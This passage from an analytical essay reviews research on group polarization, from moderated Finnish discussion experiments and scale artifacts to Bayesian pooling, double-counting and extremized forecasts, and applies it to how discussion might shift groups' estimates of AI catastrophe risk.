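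Hale argued that both processes operate and that ambiguity determines their relative weight. In his first experiment, participants answered choice dilemmas without discussion, some after learning how others had answered. When a dilemma was ambiguous, other people's answers had more influence and the dilemma's content had less. This makes sense, because people who cannot tell which answer is right have more reason to look at what others say. Hale took the influence of the content as a sign of arguments that participants had come up with on their own.

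In his second experiment, which used real discussions, participants again reported that the views of others mattered more to them when the dilemma was ambiguous, but the groups' decisions shifted only on the less ambiguous dilemmas. This is probably because people began nearer the middle when they were unsure, and groups with a weaker initial lean shifted less. Ambiguity therefore seems to make people attend more to each other without necessarily increasing polarization.

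The shifts may also need no special mechanism. According to Simply Psychology, Dorwin Cartwright suggested in 1971 that ordinary accommodation between people could produce them, and Noah Friedkin later developed this idea into a theory of unequal influence. If three people stand at 5, 5 and 8, their average is 6. If the person at 8 has half the influence and the others a quarter each, they will settle on 6.5. This produces polarization only if the more extreme members are also more influential, which would still need explaining. Perhaps they speak more, know more arguments or seem more confident, in which case the other mechanisms would still be part of the explanation.

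Many researchers doubt that the mechanisms can be separated. Myers and Lamm thought that they might amplify one another or operate at different stages of a discussion. An argument usually reveals the speaker's position, and hearing that position prompts others to think of arguments. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* summarises eleven experiments on risk, negotiation and estimates of probability, mostly carried out in West Germany, and interprets the findings through both main theories. In 2024, *Meta-analysis*, an article on research methods, gave as an example of an unanswered question whether polarization comes from the pressure of a group norm or from a change in how people understand the problem.

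Brauer and colleagues initially drew a clear distinction between the influence of others and the influence of one's own talking. They ended up calling it much fuzzier, because talking had its largest effect when other people repeated what the speaker had said. They also thought it would be impossible to isolate the effect of talking in groups that form naturally. People in such groups talk most about the subjects they also hear the most about, so a record of their conversations and changing opinions would not show whether talking or listening had changed their views.

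## When does discussion leave a like-minded group no more extreme?

The groups in the Colorado experiment had no moderator, discussion rules or briefing. People who organise public deliberation usually provide all three. In a Deliberative Poll, a format James Fishkin devised, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, seat them in small groups with trained moderators, and then survey them again. As Sunstein noted, these groups do not systematically polarize. Luskin and colleagues argue that deliberation moves people toward the policies they would favour if they had unlimited information and time to think. They accept that discussion also has purely social effects, which may include polarization.

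A random sample of citizens is not a like-minded group, though. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Samtal om svenskan* ("Conversations about Swedish") that deliberative forums normally mix people with different views. The forums' record therefore can't show whether the rules or the mix of views prevents polarization. To find out, researchers have to apply the rules to people who already agree.

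### Like-minded groups with a moderator

In 2012, Finnish political scientists ran a discussion experiment on immigration. They scored each person's attitude from 0 to 14 using fourteen survey questions, with higher scores more favourable to immigration, and left out people near the middle. They randomly assigned the 207 participants to like-minded or mixed groups. Ten groups contained only supporters of immigration, five contained only opponents, and eleven contained four supporters and four opponents. Another 369 people filled in the surveys but did not join a discussion.

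Participants first heard a short factual briefing that avoided controversial subjects such as crime. They then talked for most of four hours with a moderator, who read out rules on justifying their opinions and respecting those of others. Nobody told them whether their group was like-minded.

Opponents of immigration who talked only with other opponents became more favourable to it, by 0.67 points after the discussion and by 1.1 points three weeks later. Opponents in mixed groups moved further, by 1.8 points. Supporters in like-minded groups polarized slightly, and supporters in mixed groups did not change. Knowledge of immigration improved about equally in all groups, with correct answers rising from 43% to 63%, so members of like-minded groups did not reinforce one another's factual mistakes.

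This result is harder to interpret because people who stayed at home also changed their views. Without any discussion, opponents among them became 0.49 points more favourable and supporters 0.51 points less so, probably in large part because of regression to the mean. Compared with the opponents who stayed at home, those in like-minded groups moved toward tolerance by only about 0.2 points. Supporters in like-minded groups became more favourable, when they might have been expected to become half a point less so. The supporters therefore polarized more than their raw scores suggest, and the opponents hardly depolarized at all. Even so, five groups of opponents talked for hours and ended no more opposed, which Sunstein's law does not predict.

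Participants may also have felt that tolerant answers were more respectable, since every significant change was in that direction. But the surveys were anonymous, and the like-minded opponents' views kept changing after they went home. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, compared the participants who became more extreme with those who became more moderate. The two groups had similar socioeconomic, cognitive and affective profiles, so it does not seem that people polarize because they are a susceptible type.

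### The same groups with and without rules

All the discussion groups on immigration had a moderator, so that experiment could not show what would have happened without one. A second Finnish experiment, described by Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, added the missing comparison in 2014. Its 187 participants, all Finnish speakers, discussed the status of Swedish, the country's other national language and a compulsory school subject. All the groups were like-minded. The moderator enforced discussion rules in about half of them and only listened in the rest. The groups talked for two hours, in person or by video.

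| Camp | Discussion | Score before (0–14) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Swedish | Moderated | 4.15 | +0.32 |
| Against Swedish | Free | 4.15 | −0.25 |
| For Swedish | Moderated | 10.24 | −0.03 |
| For Swedish | Free | 10.18 | +0.37 |

High scores are favourable to Swedish, so both camps became more extreme in free discussion and neither did with a moderator. If movement toward a camp's own end of the scale counts as positive, the average shift was +0.31 in free discussion and −0.16 in moderated discussion. Regression to the mean cannot explain the difference, because people were randomly assigned to the two kinds of group. But it may have hidden some of the polarization in the free groups and caused some of the inward movement in the moderated ones.

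This is the most direct evidence that how a discussion is conducted matters, but it is not overwhelming. The difference of 0.47 points is about 3% of the scale. Lindell and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. They also treated each participant, not each group, as an independent observation. When supporters and opponents of Swedish were analysed separately, the free groups' shift was significant only among supporters. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern for attitudes to a linguistic minority. Its design is so similar that it almost certainly describes the same experiment, so the two publications should count as one result.

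Everyone in the experiment received the same neutral information pack, so access to information cannot explain the difference between the groups. The free groups polarized despite having the pack. Perhaps balanced material helps only if people use it, and a rule that they must justify their opinions makes them think about what an opponent would reply. That would bring counterarguments into a group where nobody holds the opposing view. This is only a guess, because the experiment did not separate the effect of the rules from that of the moderator.

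### Estimates of fact

Unlike attitudes to immigration or to Swedish, questions of fact have correct answers, and people who know they are guessing may have less reason to defend their first answer. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, put Democrats and Republicans into separate networks and asked them factual questions with numerical answers. Participants gave an estimate, saw the average estimate of peers from their own party, and could then revise their own, without exchanging any arguments.

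Participants' estimates became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together, even though nobody saw an answer from the other party. Becker and colleagues call this a fall in polarization, meaning the gap between the parties rather than a shift within one group. Still, the gap could narrow only if the average in at least one of these like-minded groups moved toward the other party's.

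Seeing a group's average answer can make the next average more accurate, depending on which members are willing to change their answers. Suppose the right answer is 6 and five people say 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20, which averages 10. If the people who said 12 and 20 move toward 10 and the others keep their answers, the new average will be closer to 6.

| Who moves halfway toward 10 | Estimates afterwards | New average |
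|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7, 8, 9, 11, 15 | 10 |
| Only the two highest | 4, 6, 8, 11, 15 | 8.8 |
| Everyone except the highest | 7, 8, 9, 11, 20 | 11 |

If everyone is equally willing to move, the average stays where it was. It becomes more accurate if the people who are furthest off are also the least sure of themselves, and less accurate if the person with the most extreme estimate is the most stubborn. In that last case, the group polarizes without anyone offering arguments. Turner (2021), in *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization*, simulated groups of 25 whose members moved less the more extreme their opinions were, and these groups polarized. Turner cites evidence that people do hold extreme opinions more stubbornly, but knew of no research testing whether this causes group polarization.

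The effect of discussion also depends on who listens to whom. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that whether influence made a crowd's estimate more accurate depended jointly on how centralized the network was and how the first estimates were distributed. If everybody listens to the same few people, the average estimate will move toward theirs, whether or not they are right.

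The partisan-crowds result has limited scope. In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker cautions that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that groups who want to stir up controversy might behave differently. The participants also did not exchange arguments, which Isenberg's meta-analysis found to be the stronger cause of polarization in the laboratory. Groups can polarize even on numerical questions, as Baron and Roper's participants did when they estimated how far a stationary light appeared to move in the autokinetic illusion.

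### Estimates of probability

P(doom) is a number, like the answers in the partisan-crowds experiment, but nobody can look up the correct value. The nearest laboratory evidence comes from groups that estimated the probability of an event, discussed it, and then estimated it again. Helmut Lamm's *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven experiments, almost all of which provided evidence of polarization, across a wide range of personalities and situations. The results supported persuasive arguments somewhat more than social comparison as an explanation.

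These experiments, together with Doise's 1971 reanalysis, are a reason not to assume that percentage estimates are immune to polarization. They do not show how large the effect is for probabilities, because "almost all" also counts Lamm's experiments on risk and negotiation. They also tested whether estimates became more extreme, and a more extreme estimate is not necessarily less accurate.

### Groups that cannot agree, and groups that argue about something else

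Many of the classic experiments, including Stoner's, required the group to reach a decision. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014) covers 65 groups of nurses, students and homemakers, some of which reached a consensus. Those groups polarized. Groups whose members had started close together but failed to agree became less extreme, whatever their initial average. The researchers could not assign groups to agree, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result. But if agreement matters, experiments that require it will show more polarization than free conversation produces.

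Like-minded groups can also fail to polarize because of what they argue about. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) discusses a wagering experiment in which groups backing the favourite polarized, but groups backing the underdog showed little or no systematic shift. The proposed explanation is that people choose a wager but argue about something else, such as a team's chance of winning.

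Suppose three people want to bet $10, $30 and $50 on the favourite because they put its chances at 55%, 68% and 75%. When they discuss those chances, the two bolder members are only 7 points apart, while the two more cautious ones are 13 points apart. The bolder two therefore agree first, at about $40, and the third gives in. Their average wager before the discussion was $30, so the group has polarized. If the argument has a different neutral point from the wager, the two more cautious members may be about as likely to agree first as the two bolder ones, and the shift disappears.

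This explanation depends on where the neutral point lies. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017), an earlier account of the theory, lists how groups arrive at that point as an open question. A researcher who chooses the neutral point after seeing the results could explain almost any pattern of shifts.

### Shifts that come from the scale

Some of the polarization reported in the literature may be an artifact of questionnaires whose scales are too short. Suppose four people hold opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 5, but the scale stops at 3. They will answer 0, 1, 2 and 3, which averages 1.5. After discussion, they all settle on 2, the true average of their original opinions. The recorded average rises by half a point even though the true average hasn't changed, because the answers reflect the moderates' full move up but only part of the extremist's move down.

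In a draft that forms a chapter of the dissertation, Turner and Paul Smaldino argue that many published results could be errors of this kind. For each of ten experimental results, they asked whether opinions could converge with no change in their true average and still produce the reported shift because people had to choose from a short list of answers. One example is Moscovici and Zavalloni's question about de Gaulle, which used a scale from −3 to +3.

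Convergence alone can shift the average answer by almost exactly as much as Moscovici and Zavalloni recorded, from 0.90 to 1.18. If the students' true opinions follow a bell curve around 1.2, and discussion narrows the standard deviation from 2.5 to 1.0, the average after rounding to the nearest available answer rises from 0.91 to 1.19. If the true average were 2.0, the same convergence would raise the rounded average from 1.45 to 1.93. Groups with a stronger initial lean would therefore seem to shift more, as the early researchers found.

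But this shows only that convergence could explain the data. Turner and Smaldino chose the spread of opinions that would make a false detection most likely. For convergence to explain why the same students' average attitude to Americans went from −0.61 to −1.09, the bell curve would need a standard deviation of about 4 before the discussion. More than half of the students would then have initially picked one of the two end points, which seems unlikely for such a mild average. The individual answers would show whether they did.

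Scales can hide polarization as well. Someone who has already chosen the highest answer cannot choose a higher one after the discussion. Epstein (2025) notes more generally that a bounded scale leaves unequal room to move up and down from most starting points, whereas common statistical methods assume equal room. The distances between answers matter too. *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models* (2020) describes simulated groups of 1,000 whose members chose among six answers such as "very good". The researchers ran each simulation twice, once with equal distances between the answers and once with distances taken from a YouGov survey. The final average fell between the same two answers in both runs only about 78% of the time.

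This problem is acute for probabilities. Suppose one person puts a risk at 1% and another at 50%, and after talking they both say 15%. Their average probability has fallen from 25.5% to 15%, but their average log-odds have risen from −2.30 to −1.73. Because the direction of the change can depend on the scale, a researcher should choose the scale before looking at the results.

New experiments could settle much of this by using finer scales and statistical models that account for ceiling effects and for group members' influence on each other. A September 2026 test, *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, used simulated people. Across 24 configurations, discussion moved their average by −0.09 scale points, practically no polarization. When the simulated people started at 0, 1, 2 and 3, their consensus moved 0.58 points toward the centre. Rules that should have increased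 polarization, such as one based on persuasive arguments, had no established effect, and pressure to conform lowered the shift by 0.23 points. This is weak evidence about human groups because generative agents may be more accommodating than people.

### Which conditions change the effect?

The randomized evidence cited here for like-minded groups covers only the presence of rules and a moderator. The evidence for the other conditions comes partly from comparing experiments that differed in several ways at once.

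| Condition | Likely effect on polarization | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced material | Weakens it, but may not be enough alone | New counterarguments should offset a one-sided pool, yet the free Finnish groups polarized despite a neutral information pack |
| Moderator and rules | Weaken or prevent it | The 2014 Finnish experiment, with small shifts |
| Incentive to be accurate | Probably weakens it | Members of the partisan crowds wanted to be accurate, but had no comparison group that did not |
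| Answerable question | Probably weakens it | The parties' answers converged on questions of fact, whereas groups polarized on many questions without a known answer |
| Exchange of arguments | Strengthens it when the new arguments favour the group's side, and weakens it when they favour the other | Laboratory experiments on persuasive arguments, including those in which opposing camps drew together |

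## When is a group right to end up more extreme?

A group can be right to polarize. If five doctors each notice a different symptom of the same rare disease, they should be more worried after comparing notes than any of them was before.

Suppose five people are considering a possible catastrophe. Each starts from a prior (a probability held before seeing the evidence) of 5%. Each then privately sees something that is three times likelier to turn up if the risk is real than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1−p):

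odds after = odds before × 3ⁿ

where n is the number of independent pieces of evidence. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. One piece of evidence makes that 3 to 19, or 13.6%, so all five people stand at 13.6% before they talk. Where they should end up depends on how many different things they saw.

| What the five people saw | Justified estimate after pooling | Estimate if they count five pieces |
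|---|---|---|
| Five independent pieces of evidence | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Only two distinct pieces | 32.1% | 92.7% |
| The same piece | 13.6% | 92.7% |

In the first case, five people who all thought the catastrophe unlikely are right to end up thinking it very likely. In the last case, nobody has learned anything, so nobody should move. But if the group mistakenly counts each member's worry as a separate piece of evidence, it will still move to 92.7%. Someone who saw only the estimates before and after could not tell this group from the well-informed one.

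### Pooling separate information

Someone who knows little should stay close to the prior, while a group that knows more can move further from it, in whichever direction the evidence points. *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Roux and Sobel, 2015) gives conditions under which this makes rational groups' decisions vary more than those of rational individuals.

Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, derive the size of the shift for a quantity with a prior centred on zero. Let P₀ be the precision of the prior (one divided by its variance) and P₁ the precision of each person's private signal. If I people share independent signals, then

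group estimate = average individual estimate × I(P₀ + P₁) / (P₀ + I·P₁)

The multiplier is above 1 for any group of two or more. In their example, P₀ is 4, P₁ is 1, and three people receive signals of 0, 1 and 2. Their individual estimates are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, but together they should estimate 0.43, which is more extreme than any of the three. With these precisions, the multiplier never exceeds 5, however many people join.

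In *On the relationship between individual and group decisions*, Sobel (2014) proves more generally that if an observer knows nothing about the information people had, almost any finite record of individual recommendations and group decisions is consistent with everyone being rational. For example, two engineers might each find one fault in a machine. Each fault is harmless alone, so both say the machine is safe. If the two faults are dangerous in combination, the engineers should conclude after talking that the machine is unsafe, although neither thought so before.

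Sobel uses this to criticise psychologists who treat polarization as a sign of bad decisions. The criticism is fair, but the proof doesn't show that any actual group was rational. It assumes that groups pool their information perfectly, and the groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment clearly did not.

Pooling is also harder when people exchange only their estimates. If everyone knows that the others started from 5%, a person who says 13.6% must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of three. If the starting points are unknown, that person might instead have started at 13.6% and seen no evidence. Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, model deliberation between people whose priors may differ. They find that when those priors are independent of one another, some private information stays hidden, and in large groups communication breaks down entirely.

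### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Anna reads a report and tells Ben and Carla about it, and Ben then repeats it to Carla. If Carla started at 5% and the report has a likelihood ratio of three, she should move to 13.6%. If she counts the report twice because two people told her about it, she will move to 32.1%.

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. In the model, a person's influence depends on how well connected she is as well as on her accuracy. If people mistake repetition for new evidence, a closed group could keep shifting after its members have run out of new arguments.

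Glaeser and Sunstein build on this model with "Credulous Bayesians", people who update sensibly but treat what others tell them as more independent and more representative than it is. The table uses their formulas to show the average squared error of the group's estimate, with the same precisions as before, 4 for the prior and 1 for each signal.

| Group size | Independent signals | One shared signal, counted once | One shared signal, counted as independent |
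|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Someone with no signal who answered zero would have an average squared error of 0.25, so three people who share one source and count it three times do worse than someone who knows nothing. They also become more confident as their accuracy falls, since they believe their error is only 0.14.

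Nearly the same mathematics applies if people have different sources but similar backgrounds, because they tend to make similar mistakes. In Glaeser and Sunstein's model, mixing two groups with different sources reduces everyone's error, but it helps people who double-count more than it helps people who reason perfectly.

There is good evidence that many people double-count. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to make estimates from signals that partly repeated one another. They scored each participant on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 among 47 people in the main version, and 0.65 when the stakes were higher. In a simpler version the median was 0, though individuals varied a lot. So people can often avoid double-counting when the overlap is easy to work out. The overlap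 is usually harder to work out in conversation, where people may not say or remember where they heard something.

Glaeser and Sunstein think that double-counting explains the Colorado experiment better than real learning does. Affirmative action and same-sex unions had been debated in public for years, and in their view the discussions added essentially nothing. That is plausible, but they don't count the arguments that people exchanged, and a familiar argument may still have been new to somebody. They also cite an experiment in which 19% of people asked alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of people confronted with four others who agreed. Some of the 58% may have gone along in public without changing their minds.

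That Boulder and Colorado Springs moved in opposite directions isn't decisive either. On a question with a true answer, two groups that move apart cannot both be getting closer to it, but each may be reasoning well from different information. They can even diverge after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one hiring panel has learned that a job needs speed and another that it needs care. If both then read that a candidate is fast and careless, one will think better of her and the other worse. Andreoni and Mylovanov study this kind of case in *Diverging Opinions* (2012), where people form a one-dimensional opinion from two-dimensional information. If the panels differed only in their information, sharing it should bring them back into agreement. Yet in Andreoni and Mylovanov's work, disagreements persisted even when people knew about them.

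### Why researchers make averaged forecasts more extreme

Forecasting researchers often collect probabilities from many people separately, average them, and then push the average further from 50%, which is called extremizing. Satopää (2014) notes that averaged forecasts predict better when they can fall outside the range of the individual forecasts, as the five people's estimate did when it rose from 13.6% to 92.7%.

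Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this works. One reason is that the probability scale has limits. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster can err upward by at most 1 point but downward by up to 99, so errors pull the average toward the middle. Taking the median avoids this problem. The other reason, which affects the median too, is that forecasters know they lack information others may have, so they stay closer to 50%. If several people say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all of those reasons could justifiably be more than 60% confident.

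Baron and colleagues extremize an average p with the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1−p)ᵃ)

which multiplies its log-odds by a. They tested this on forecasts of international events from 1,973 people, using 80 questions with two possible answers. The best value of a was 2.43 for the average of self-described experts and 3.08 for everyone else. The experts presumably needed less correction because they already knew more of the available information. Extremizing lowered the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, from 0.187 to 0.148 for the experts and from 0.196 to 0.139 for the others. These gains are slightly flattering because the researchers chose a after seeing the outcomes.

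The formula can mislead when an event is rare, because it pushes every estimate away from 50%. With a = 2.43, it would turn the five people's 13.6% into 1.1%, even though all their evidence pointed to a higher risk. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing more precisely as a move away from the prior. Multiplying the average's distance from the 5% prior by 2.43, again in log-odds, raises the estimate to 43.2%. Multiplying that distance by 5 gives 92.7%, the correct answer for five independent pieces of evidence.

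Extremizing also assumes that the forecasters have not already shared what they know. If they have, their estimates may include one another's evidence, and extremizing the average would count that evidence again. Baron and colleagues have seen cases where the best value of a was below 1, meaning the average should move toward the middle, presumably because the forecasts were much too extreme.

### Can reasonable people expect to become more extreme?

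Polarization is predictable, and this seems to conflict with a basic rule of probability. If E is something a person might learn, her present estimate p should satisfy

p = P(E) × (her estimate if E) + P(not E) × (her estimate if not E)

If someone expects an evening with her friends to raise her estimate from 10% to 20%, then either 10% is too low now or 20% will be too high afterwards.

Honest pooling doesn't break this rule. Suppose that 60% of people who look into the question find the evidence in the five-person example if the risk is real, and 20% find it if it isn't. A member whose estimate is 13.6% is about to ask one other person what they found. There is a 25% chance that they also found the evidence, which would raise her estimate to 32.1%, and a 75% chance that they didn't, which would lower it to 7.3%. Weighted by their chances, these average 13.6%, so she should expect no change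 on average. A psychologist who has already read everyone's private answers can predict which way she will move, because he knows more than she does. But once she knows that the others have independently reached the same view, she should adjust for it immediately, before anyone gives a reason. After that, she should not be able to foresee her estimate drifting upward.

Some philosophers think even foreseeable polarization can be reasonable. In *Rational social and political polarization* (2019), Daniel Singer and colleagues simulated people who exchange reasons but cannot remember them all. Groups that forgot reasons at random, or forgot the weakest ones, tended to converge. When members forgot reasons that conflicted with their overall view, the groups split into lasting camps. Singer and colleagues argue that this last policy is reasonable for people with limited memories.

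Singer and colleagues make a good case that sensible people may have to forget selectively. They are less convincing if they mean that such people should trust the estimate they are left with, because a person who forgets the other side's points can still remember that she tends to forget them, and lower her confidence to compensate.

Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that the rule can fail when evidence is ambiguous, so that people cannot be sure how they should respond to it. In one of his word puzzles, a fair coin is tossed and a woman sees a string of letters with gaps. The gaps can be filled to make a word if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads. If she finds nothing, there may be no word, or she may have missed it.

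Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one. After a failure, her estimate for heads should fall to 33% under Bayes' rule, and her average estimate over many puzzles would stay at 50%. If she is unsure how strongly a failure counts against heads and lowers her estimate only to 40%, her average will be 55%. Someone who responds the same way but whose solvable strings come with tails will average 45%. Dorst argues that both can be reasonable, since each search still makes them more accurate on average, and he reports an experiment in which people's estimates diverged in this way.

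Looking for flaws in an argument is similar to solving a word puzzle, because success is clearer evidence than failure. People who search hardest for flaws in the arguments they dislike will predictably become surer of their own side. They could correct for this shift with word puzzles by checking the answers, but they may not be able to on questions where they never learn the answer. Even then, an outsider who knows which arguments they examined most closely can discount their confidence.

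### Separating justified from unjustified shifts

A shift is justified only by new information, so the people who moved should be able to name something they learned, such as a fact, an argument or another person's independent judgment. Hearing a familiar point again, or from someone more enthusiastic, doesn't count. If members move just as far when they exchange nothing new, the discussion has probably made them more confident but no better informed.

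A group must also trace new information to its origin, because the number of sources matters more than the number of people. Before they talk, members could write down what they know and where they learned it, so the group can check for overlap.

Even five independent pieces of evidence can mislead a group if the people who found none are absent. Suppose fifteen people looked into the risk, each with the same 60% chance of seeing evidence if the risk is real and 20% chance if it isn't. Five saw evidence and formed a group, while ten saw nothing and left. Each of those ten results should halve the odds, because seeing nothing has a probability of 40% if the risk is real and 80% if it isn't. Together, the fifteen results justify an estimate of 1.2%. The five who stayed can share everything they know, count each piece of evidence only once, and still arrive at 92.7%.

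People often overlook this. *A Model of Persuasion* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2000) describes people who treat those they listen to as a representative sample of everyone with useful information. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments on this problem. Some participants corrected fully for the information they could not see, but many others answered exactly as if they had ignored it. To correct for the missing side, the five people would have to find out how many others had looked into the risk and what those others had found.

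## What does the theory predict for discussion of AI risk?

The theory's prediction depends on the reference point. If a group of AI safety researchers puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average, then relative to 50%, the middle of the probability scale, the group leans towards there being no catastrophe, and discussion should lower its estimate. But people outside the community might say 2%. Relative to that estimate, the group leans towards catastrophe, and discussion should raise its estimate.

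| Group's average | Prediction measured from 50% | Prediction measured from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Rise | Rise |
| 20% | Fall | Rise |
| 1% | Fall | Fall |

Anyone who argues that group polarization has raised the estimates of a group like this one is therefore assuming a reference point below 20%. The assumption is reasonable, but the psychologists who first studied group forecasts did not make it.

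### The trouble with 50%

Lamm and Trommsdorff, in *Group Influences on Probability Judgments Concerning Social and Political Change*, asked male students how likely each of 14 desirable conditions was to hold by the year 2000. The conditions included all wage-earners working 30 hours a week or less, and Israelis and Arabs living together in peace. A few months later, nine groups of three or four students discussed the items and agreed on a joint estimate for each. Before the discussion, the groups' average estimates were 19 points away from 50%. Their joint estimates were 28 points away, and when the members answered privately again, their averages were 25 points away.

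This is not good evidence that a group at 20% should move down, because the individual members hardly became more extreme. Their estimates were about 28 points from 50% before the discussion and 29 points from it at the end. The group averages had started closer to 50% because estimates on opposite sides of it cancelled out, as in the earlier example of four people with one dissenter. Researchers whose estimates all lie between 10% and 30% are already on the same side, so their average cannot shift in this way.

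The same difference explains why Doise's reanalysis contradicted the original study. *Modification of a Judgmental Style Through Group Interaction* (Kogan and Wallach, 1966) reported that students' judgments became less extreme once their groups had reached agreement. It measured how far each person was from the middle, whereas *An apparent exception to the extremization of collective judgments* (Doise, 1971) measured how far the average was from it.

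There is still a weak case for expecting estimates to fall. Lamm and Trommsdorff also had 13 students answer twice without discussion, and their estimates drifted about 4 points towards 50%. The estimates of students in the groups did not, so discussion may have prevented this drift.

The larger problem is that hardly anyone would consider a 50% chance of human extinction a neutral view. A better reference point is what people would believe without the group's arguments, much as forecasters who extremize do better to move their estimates away from the prior than away from 50%. But 2% isn't the only reasonable reference point either, because the figure depends on which outsiders one asks, and the group's members may be comparing themselves with different people.

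### What each mechanism measures from

The explanations of polarization differ on what sets the direction of a shift, and none of them needs the middle of the scale.

| Mechanism | What sets the direction | When a group at 20% should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | The arguments that members have not yet heard | When most of them point to a high risk |
| Social comparison | The answers that members admire | When a higher estimate earns respect |
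| Self-categorization | The outsiders with whom members compare themselves | When those outsiders give lower estimates |
| Repeated expression | The view that each member keeps stating | When members mostly argue that the risk is high |
| Growing confidence | The answer people give when they are unsure | When that answer is below 20% |

If persuasive arguments cause the shift, its direction depends on how the members got to 20%. One person may have started at 2% and moved up after reading about the danger. Another may have started at 50%, on the grounds that nobody knows, and moved down after hearing objections. If each argument is worth 0.5 in log-odds, as in the earlier example, the first person knows about five more arguments for a high risk than against it, and the second knows about three more against than for. When people like the first share their arguments, their estimates should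 rise, and the estimates of a group like the second should fall, although a survey before the discussion would show both groups at 20%.

Self-categorization theory predicts that a group will move toward its most typical member, as measured by the meta-contrast ratio. Suppose five researchers estimate the probability of AI catastrophe at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. If they compare themselves with outsiders at 2%, the most typical member is the one at 25%, so the group should move up. If they compare themselves with colleagues at 40%, it is the one at 15%, so the group should move down. Many AI safety researchers may have rivals on both sides, some who dismiss extinction as science fiction and others who consider it nearly certain. In that position, Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, would predict no shift.

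### Asking about danger and asking about probability

A group could become more certain that AI is a grave danger while lowering its estimate of the probability of catastrophe, because the two questions have different midpoints and some arguments bear on only one of them. For example, someone may come to think that extinction is worse than she had realised because it would also prevent all future generations. This gives her a reason to call AI a graver danger, but not to call extinction more likely.

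In *Pessimism-Optimism and Risk Taking in Individual and Group Contexts*, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Kogan asked students how likely the risky option in each of several choice dilemmas would have to be to succeed before they would recommend it, and how likely it actually was to succeed. In seven groups that discussed the required chance, it fell from about 51% to 40%, the usual risky shift, but members' private estimates of the actual chance also fell, from 52% to 43%. They had become more willing to recommend a gamble that they now thought less likely to succeed. In nine other groups that discussed the actual chance, estimates of it fell from 47% to 40%, while the chance they required hardly changed.

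Students who answered twice without discussion also became more pessimistic, but only by 2 or 3 points. Estimates in the experiment began close to 50%, where the classic rule predicts little movement. The researchers suggested that groups pool the "things that might go wrong". Conversations about building powerful AI are largely about what might go wrong, so this pooling could raise P(doom) whichever way a group leaned at first.

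Discussion did not increase pessimism when Lamm and Trommsdorff asked about the year 2000. They thought the increase might occur only when people judge an action that could succeed or fail, and not when they judge a future state of the world. Questions about AI catastrophe can be of either kind. Discussion might make a group more pessimistic about whether a company's plan for controlling a powerful system will work, but not about whether humans will still exist in 2100. Even if discussion does make people more pessimistic, it may be correcting a mistake, since individuals tend to overrate the chances of events they want. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Kogan acknowledged that the groups' lower estimates might be more accurate.

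The units in which a group gives its answer can also affect how deliberation shifts it. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 3,000 people in over 500 mock juries. Ratings of how severe a punishment should be followed Sunstein's law, but when jurors set damages in dollars, the jury's award was systematically higher than the amount its median member had favoured before deliberating. *Deliberating About Dollars* attributes this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one.

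A jury award can't go below zero and has no obvious midpoint, and P(doom) is similar for somebody who starts at a few per cent. It may be easier to argue that 10% can't be ruled out than that it can. But in a group where high numbers sound hysterical, low ones could be easier to argue for. The juries also had to agree on an award, so some of the shift in awards may be only a choice shift.

### Groups that doubt the risk

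Sceptical groups should lower their estimates after discussion, whether the reference point is 50% or 2%. In an interview on Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the arguments for a singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence. He would prefer people to work on poverty, disease and authoritarianism. Sceptics who exchange objections like his draw on a one-sided pool of arguments, as worried people do when they exchange scenarios. They also have a rival group to define themselves against.

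A sceptical group's shift would be hard to see. Suppose discussion raises a worried group's estimate by 0.7 log-odds and lowers a sceptical group's by the same amount. If the worried group starts at 20% and the sceptical group at 1%, they end at about 33% and 0.5%. A researcher who measured in percentage points would conclude that only the worried group had polarized.

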